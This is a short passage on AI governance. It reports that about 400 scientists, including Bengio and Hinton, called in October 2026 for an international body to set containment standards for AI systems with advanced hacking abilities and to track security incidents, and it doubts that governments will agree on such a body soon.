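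Some scientists want a new institution with more authority. In October 2026 about 400 of them, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough, so they weren't asking for another pledge review. The body's staff could probably keep a list of pledges too, but governments haven't yet agreed on who should keep that list, so they seem unlikely to agree soon on who should set the standards.
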